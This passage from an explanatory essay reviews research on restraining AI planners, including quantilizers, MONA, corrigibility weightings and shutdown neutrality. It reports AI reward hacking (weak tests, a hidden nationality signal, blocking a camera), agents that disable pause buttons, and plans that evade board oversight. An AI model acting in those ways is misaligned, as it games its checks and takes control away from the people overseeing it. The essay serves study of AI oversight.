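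The limit also applies to harm that the evaluator doesn't measure. If plans from the base cause an average of 0.5 units of hidden harm, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 causes an average of at most 5 units. Carey shows that this guarantee can fail if some plans have hidden benefits, because the benefits offset harm in the average. Suppose 90% of plans have 10 units of hidden benefit and the rest do 90 units of hidden harm. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 might choose only from the harmful tenth.

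### Why the base distribution matters

Turner and Tadepalli proved that quantilizers still favor larger sets of options for most criteria when the base is uniform. This is consistent with the limit of 1/*q*. In their Pac-Man example, two of the three outcomes involve survival, so a uniform base gives survival a probability of 67%, and a limit of ten times that has no effect because it is over 100%.

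A quantilizer protects against power-seeking plans only if they are rare in the base. A uniform base gives every option the same weight, so swapping the scores can redirect the choice toward the larger set, as retargetability requires. In a base of human plans, the weights differ between options and stay the same when the scores change. If only one human plan in 10,000 involved removing everyone who might object, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 times, whatever the criterion.

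A quantilizer protects much less against ordinary accumulation. If 10% of human project plans include spare capacity, long contracts and standing access, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 could choose such a plan every time. Developers could remove these plans from the base distribution, but they would then have to decide which ordinary precautions count as seeking power.

Very hard tasks also strain the method. In an earlier hypothetical case, 0.1% of candidates sought power and had a 30% chance of success, while the rest had a 0.1% chance. If the evaluator ranks these plans correctly, the results are:

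| *q* | Chance of choosing a power-seeking plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 30% |

At each setting, nearly all the gain in success comes from choosing power-seeking plans more often. The managers would do better with a generator that produced good ordinary plans, since those could also reach the top fraction.

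Repeated use weakens the limit because the factors multiply. If an agent quantilizes six choices in a row with *q* at 0.1, a sequence with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution could become certain. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, under an assumption about how costs arise. A pipeline can avoid much of the problem by quantilizing once over complete plans, as long as the executors don't then make many optimized choices.

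Developers more often penalize a model's average distance from a base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes alignment training as maximizing expected reward minus such a penalty, and reports more reward hacking when the penalty is smaller. The usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the base model's.

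A limit on this average is weaker than a quantilizer's limit on every plan. With *q* at 0.1, a quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. A model limited only to that KL divergence could raise a plan's probability from 1% to about 64%, whereas the quantilizer can't raise it above 10%.

Taking the best of many drafts sets no fixed limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that as the number of drafts grows, the chosen response can differ greatly from the model's typical responses, which are the ones the evaluator scores reliably. The paper suggests lowering a response's score when the evaluator is uncertain about it. This could help when an evaluator overrates an unfamiliar plan, but a familiar plan like Plan 3 that actually improves the chance of success would keep its advantage.

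Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks with misleading rewards, using human demonstrations as the base. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over.

Quantilizers did better than the ordinary learners on the true goal in all three tasks. But they clearly beat simple imitation only on the hopping task, with *q* at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. Carey points out that the trained models only approximated true quantilizers, so the guarantee may not have carried over.

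### Rewarding human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes giving an AI agent the objective of increasing people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. The other methods in this section restrain the system instead.

A goal here is a set of possible outcomes that a person might want. For each person *h* and goal *g*, the agent estimates *V*(*h*, *g*), the probability that the person would reach the goal by trying, given the agent's own behavior and the person's limitations. It then calculates:

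*X*(*h*) = sum over *g* of *V*(*h*, *g*)^ζ

Power(*h*) = log₂ *X*(*h*)

Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has a power of 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 favors reliable choices. With ζ at 2, two goals that the person can reach with certainty give an *X* of 2, while four goals that each have a 50% chance of being reached give an *X* of only 1.

The agent combines these figures in a way that protects people who have little power:

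score for a state = −(sum over *h* of 1/*X*(*h*))^η

The exponent η is slightly above 1, which discourages sacrificing power at one time for more at another. Suppose two people each have two guaranteed options, so the sum of the reciprocals is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If a plan leaves one of them with a single option, and so no real choice, the sum rises above 1 and the score falls, however many options the other person gains.

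The objective adds up these scores over time, discounting later ones. It contains no separate task reward, so using it in a pipeline would require either adding it to the managers' criterion or relying on the managers' increased power to make the task worthwhile. Either way, it could penalize Plan 3 even if no one thought to mention the review, because the waiver makes it harder to stop the work, an outcome the board might want. The measure would not penalize the plan's spare computing unless that computing reduced what people could do.

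The agent needs a model of which outcomes people could bring about, how often they act from habit, how well they choose, and what they expect others to do. It also has to know who counts as a person, but it doesn't need to know what anyone wants.

Estimates of people's competence can greatly affect how much choice they get. If an agent can offer any number of options, each serving a different goal, the best number is about:

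(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

The parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the right option. With ζ at 2, the agent would offer about six options if β is 2, and 19 if β is 3. An agent that underestimated people would therefore give them fewer choices, and this would count as empowering them under the measure.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. The agent didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This setting, with one agent and one person on a small grid, is much simpler than a hospital group, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

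They found several possible problems themselves. An agent doing research on people's behalf might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. It might encourage people to hold false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs helped them reach their goals. An agent with both a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too.

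A pipeline with no wish to survive could make the same mistake. If its evaluator overestimated how much the system helped people, it would give a high score to a plan that kept the system running against their wishes. AUP would penalize this plan because avoiding a pause increases what the system can do. Using both criteria would catch some cases that either would miss alone, though both depend on accurate predictions of what the plan would change.

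## Criteria that judge steps and respect for oversight instead of outcomes

Budgets, impact penalties and quantilizers mostly restrain a criterion that still rewards results. An evaluator can also score what a plan does along the way, for example by checking whether the managers would approve of each step or whether people could still stop the work. Turner found a mathematical reason to think scoring actions makes a difference.

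### Scoring actions as well as observations

Turner compared criteria that score different records of the same events. An observation history lists everything the system observes from start to finish, while an action-observation history also lists every action it takes. In an environment without chance events, most criteria that score observation histories favor keeping control. Criteria that score action-observation histories don't have this tendency.

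For example, suppose a system has a screen and makes three moves. On the first, it either shuts down or continues. On each of the next two, it presses a left or a right button. If it continued, the screen shows which button it pressed. If it shut down, the buttons do nothing and the screen stays blank, although a log still records the presses.

Shutting down leaves one possible observation history, a blank screen throughout, while continuing allows four, one for each sequence of presses. If each history's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, the highest-scoring history involves continuing 80% of the time.

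If a criterion also scores the log, there are four histories to compare on each side. Swapping the scores of matching histories turns every criterion that favors continuing into one that favors shutdown, and vice versa, so equally many criteria favor each. A third kind of criterion scores only the final screen, which can be blank, left or right.

| What the criterion scores | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after continuing | Chance that continuing is best |
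|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Every screen | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Every screen and every button press | 4 | 4 | 50% |

With ten button presses instead of two, the figure for every screen rises to 99.9% and the other two figures stay the same. A criterion that judges the whole course of events but ignores the system's own actions can therefore strengthen the tendency to keep control.

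The split is even only because the log records presses that have no effect. If the log stopped at shutdown, the shutdown branch would have one history again, and most criteria would favor continuing. A written plan can also list actions that have no effect, but plans that end early usually list fewer actions.

Turner's result shows that a criterion can avoid the tendency, but not that scoring steps is safe. In the example, half the random criteria that score button presses still favor continuing. Random criteria of this kind aren't useful either, since Turner notes that the best behavior under them looks like random twitching.

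Every outcome-based criterion is also a criterion over action-observation histories that ignores the actions. The hospital group's evaluator could read every line of Plan 3 and still score only its cost and chance of success. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recounts Rohin Shah's related point that any behavior is optimal under some way of scoring complete histories. Whether a step-based criterion restrains a pipeline therefore depends on which steps it rewards.

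### Approval of steps

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would most approve of rather than the one with the best predicted results. An evaluator built on this idea would score each step in a plan by how strongly the managers approve of it. They might approve of renting servers but object to waiving the review, even if they agree the waiver would make success more likely.

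Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize the reward for its current action plus all the rewards it can expect later. MONA uses only:

score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. A model trained this way can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the model no incentive to control later states or rewards. The model still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by misleading a human rater.

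They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass, so it earned a high reward but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The MONA-trained model earned less reward but wrote better code.

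In the second environment, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's reward fell sharply. The same change made little difference to the MONA-trained model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

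The third environment was a gridworld in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both, while agents trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. Blocking the camera resembles waiving the hospital group's review, since both remove something that could end the work.

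Systems trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward in all three environments, but the lost reward came from behavior the designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues expect a more serious drawback for very capable systems, which could no longer learn good strategies that their overseers don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. The researchers think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained with MONA to learn such a move. They didn't recommend the method for the AI systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm.

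### When approval depends on usefulness

MONA guards against plans that the overseer doesn't understand, but Plan 3 is easy to understand. Suppose the managers approve of each step according to how much it would help them finish on time. Plan 2's extra resources add a net 7 points of approval, and waiving the review adds another 4. Plan 3 therefore wins by the same margins as before.

Scoring the steps separately makes no difference if the approver values each step only for its contribution to success. The managers would have to object to the waiver for some other reason, such as the board's loss of control.

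Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when approval depended on results. In the loan environment, they let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten application. Again, the model being trained learned to convey nationality, because this helped the frozen copy. They expect the same problem if an overseer relies on a prediction market. Traders who noticed the hidden clue would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve of the rewritten application without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

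In the version they consider among the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer finished the task personally. This test would rule out steps that only a machine could exploit. But it would not rule out the waiver, because the hospital managers would also find it easier to meet the deadline without a review.

MONA also can't prevent a model from exploiting the overseer's mistakes within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A generator that submits a complete plan takes one very large step, so MONA would not stop it from learning to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

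They add that this is more likely if the model can explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer judges it. Such training would reward persuasive explanations as well as honest ones, which complicates Drexler's advice to reject poorly explained plans.

### Bans on kinds of action

Managers can also forbid some steps. Farquhar and colleagues give two examples, stopping a computer-using agent from permanently deleting files and keeping a data-center controller within a safe range. They think such limits work best when people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach any given result.

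The hospital project can reach the same result in many ways. When the managers in the earlier example banned waivers, the pipeline chose a plan that moved the records and deleted the old database before the board met. A broader ban on anything that makes it harder for the board to stop the work would exclude both this plan and the one that used waivers. A ban on signing waivers is much easier to check, though. To apply the broader ban, the evaluator would have to predict the effects of each step, and it could make the same mistakes as when it predicts success.

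### Ranking oversight above the task

Another option is to give oversight priority over the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this with five separate scores. A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, Nayebi's scores are:

1. Deference, which is +1 if the system waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
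2. Switch access, which falls with any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the system says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, a version of the attainable utility penalty for systems that can't observe everything.
5. Task reward, which always lies between −*B* and *B*.

The system maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ are positive, each is smaller than the one before, and they satisfy three conditions:

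α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅

α₄ > 2*B*α₅/*c*

Here *c* is the smallest impact penalty that an irreversible action can incur, and it is at most 1. The third condition ensures that no gain in task reward can make up for such an action.

If *B* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Acting without approval then lowers the deference part of the total by 20 compared with waiting. It can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from lying, impact and task reward together, so waiting is always better.

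Nayebi proves that in a single round, any system that maximizes this sum will wait for approval, leave the off switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. It pursues the task only within those limits. The proof assumes that the five scores are exact and that the system finds the best action.

Another theorem allows for errors. It limits the chance that the system acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step to at most:

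(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

Each Δ is a safety margin that depends on how far the weights are from violating one of the conditions. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, and the first factor is 3.2. If both errors are 0.002, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%. If the scoring error is 0.1, the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee, even though 0.1 is small on a scale from −29 to 17. The scoring error is the largest error in any possible situation, so misjudging one unusual plan could remove the guarantee even if the model scored ordinary plans accurately.

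A further theorem covers systems that make repeated decisions and create new agents, but it applies only if γ is below 1/9, so that a reward one step ahead counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. The theorem requires each margin to be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with *B*α₅ in place of α₅. The third margin can't be greater than α₄, and the sum is always more than 4α₄, so the requirement can't be met if γ is 1/9 or more. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights when γ is close to 1, but no choice of weights can raise the limit above 1/9.

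The single-round theorem is a closer fit for a pipeline that scores each plan once. Deference and truthfulness would not exclude Plan 3, because the system could describe the plan honestly and wait for the managers to approve it. Switch access would count against the plan if the evaluator treated the board's review as part of the off switch. With the weights above and the chance of success as the task reward, a drop of 0.6 percentage points in the chance that the board could stop the work would outweigh Plan 3's extra 0.04.

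Task reward could still outweigh a smaller drop under a weighted sum. A strict ranking would prevent this by comparing task rewards only when plans tie on every higher-ranked criterion. But tiny differences could then decide the result. A plan that left the board a 98.1% chance of stopping the work would beat one that left it a 98.0% chance, even if the second were far more likely to succeed.

Nayebi also proves that a system can defer to people and still do harm, since people may approve harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that people stop the system whenever they expect continuing to be worse than stopping. Managers anxious about a deadline might let it continue anyway.

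### No preference about when shutdown happens

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) pairs every act with an instruction to shut down or not, and requires that preferences over acts and preferences over shutdown not depend on each other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes separating the two by giving a system no preferences about how long it runs before shutdown.

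Under Thornley's proposal, the system can prefer one course of events to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. When the times differ, it chooses at random. A small improvement to one option would break an ordinary tie, but the system would not prefer a twelve-month run to a three-month run however much someone improved the longer run, so its preferences are incomplete.

Real plans rarely fix the time of shutdown, and only make some times more likely than others. Thornley proves that, under some further assumptions, a system with these preferences picks the plan with the highest value of:

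sum over shutdown times *t* of value(plan, given shutdown at *t*)

The formula leaves out how likely each shutdown time is under the plan. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares a system that judges plans this way to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. That person could still make long-term plans but would see no point in trying to live longer.

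A plan evaluator could apply this by assigning the same chance of a halt to every plan. Suppose Plan 3's 4-point advantage over Plan 2 comes entirely from the risk that the board will halt the work at its review, and that Plan 1 faces the same risk as Plan 2. The table uses a fixed 95.8% chance that the work continues.

| Plan | Chance that the work continues | Chance of success if it does | Ordinary score | Score with a fixed chance of a halt |
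|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 95.8% | 83.5% | 70 | 70 |
| Plan 2 | 95.8% | 96% | 77 | 77 |
| Plan 3 | Nearly 100% | 96% | 81 | 77 |

The waiver no longer adds anything to the score, so Plan 2 scores highest if obtaining the waiver has even a small downside. The managers don't have to decide how much the board's review is worth. But Plan 2 still scores higher than Plan 1, because its extra resources help whenever the work continues.

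This method fails for the plan that moves the records and deletes the old database before the board meets. That plan has a 0.95 chance of success whether or not the board then halts the work, so it still gets the highest score, 80. Holding the chance of a halt fixed removes the reward for preventing one, but not the reward for finishing before a halt could matter.

Thornley acknowledges a related kind of recklessness. A system might steal money for its user even if the theft made an early shutdown very likely, because it ignores that effect. He replies that people can then shut the system down and retrain it. But retraining would not restore the hospital group's deleted records.

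### Training a system to be neutral about shutdown

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences of this kind. Their agents collected coins in small gridworlds, each with a button that delayed shutdown. Every agent ran through the same gridworld many times and could not remember its earlier choices. The reward for collecting a coin was:

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is the number of times the agent has chosen the same run length before, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The coin is worth *c*, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. In the gridworld experiments, λ was 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one twice. On the third run, the reward is multiplied by 0.9 for the long one and by about 1.11 for the short one. Since the agent can't remember its earlier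 choices, it does best by choosing at random.

The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its choices between lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected for the length it chose. Both have a maximum of 1 when there are two lengths. In gridworlds they had not seen in training, agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. Their usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained with ordinary rewards. A language model that chose among written descriptions of similar options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

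A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test that is closer to evaluating plans, in which language models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown occurred. The training reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. It only partly succeeded, because in theory a neutral system would never accept the loss.

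In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality can greatly reduce performance. The usefulness measure compares an agent only with the best it could do in a run of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long run. An ordinary agent would delay shutdown and collect 100, while a neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average and still receive a perfect usefulness score. Making the long run more valuable would increase the loss without changing the neutral agent's choice.

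Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins is closer to the usual meaning of usefulness. They use the other measure because an agent that maximized coins would have to prefer longer runs. Choosing at random would lead to losses less often in real projects, where every plan leaves some chance of shutdown at each time. A neutral evaluator would then pick the plan with the best results across those times, but it would give no credit for preventing an unnecessary shutdown.

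Thorstad also questions whether systems need this training. Thornley proved that an agent will prevent shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running, assuming that it doesn't care about the act of interfering with the shutdown button. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects people's requests would care. He compares this to his dog, which will drop something it wants to eat when asked. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous.

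In a pipeline, a rule about obeying requests would not count against Plan 3, because the waiver takes effect before the board has asked for anything. To penalize Plan 3, the criterion would have to reward preserving the board's ability to make a request later.

### Combining results with continued control

Byrnes argues that useful AI systems need preferences about outcomes, because the work he most wants from AI, such as original research and new inventions, requires planning for distant results. An evaluator that scored plans only on respect for oversight could give its top score to a plan that did nothing. But Byrnes sees no reason why a system's preferences should be only about outcomes, since people have other preferences too and have still invented rocket engines.

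His proposal resembles a plan evaluator. A system that makes paperclips would judge how well each plan fits two ideas, that there will eventually be many paperclips and that humans will remain in control. It would then combine the two judgments, perhaps as a weighted average. The second idea covers the whole course of the plan, because a system that only had to leave humans in control at the end could take control and give it back much later.

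One commenter on the essay argued that control also depends on what would happen if people made a different choice. Suppose a criterion rewards the system for turning off whenever someone presses the off switch. The system could score well by manipulating people into never pressing it. To avoid this, the evaluator should estimate what would happen if the board tried to stop the work at each stage, even if the board probably won't try.

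The hospital group could add such an estimate to its criterion:

score = outcome score + *w* × control

Control here means the chance that the board could stop the work with the old records intact, taken at the stage where that chance is lowest. The control figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Plan | Outcome score | Control | Score with *w* = 5 | Score with *w* = 20 | Score with *w* = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
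| Plan 1 | 70 | 0.95 | 74.75 | 89 | 212.5 |
| Plan 2 | 77 | 0.90 | 81.5 | 95 | 212 |
| Plan 3 | 81 | 0.30 | 82.5 | 87 | 126 |
| Delete the old database before the review | 80 | 0.40 | 82 | 88 | 140 |

Plan 2 ranks first if *w* is between about 7 and 140. The managers then give up 4 points of outcome score to keep the board's control. Plan 3 ranks first if *w* is lower. If *w* is higher, Plan 1 ranks first, and the managers give up another 7 points for a small increase in control.

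Byrnes accepts that a system that cares only about future results will be better at producing them. He regards this as unavoidable, not as a flaw in the design. Organizations that compete on results would therefore be tempted to lower the weight on control.

A weight that works for one task may also be too low for a more valuable one. If moving the records were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, Plan 3's higher chance of success would give it a 40-unit advantage over Plan 2, while Plan 2's advantage in control would be worth only 12 units with *w* at 20. The managers could instead reject any plan with control below 0.8 and choose the remaining plan with the best outcome score. Plan 2 would then beat Plan 3 however valuable the task was.

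This kind of minimum depends on accurate estimates of control. Suppose the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A plan whose true control is 0.3 then has a 0.6% chance of passing. But if the generator submits 100 such plans and the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass, and it could then be chosen for its higher outcome score.

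Byrnes suggests that a system could detect plans that lead to situations where its idea of control breaks down, and then lower their scores or ask people about them. He considers it an open question whether this would work reliably.
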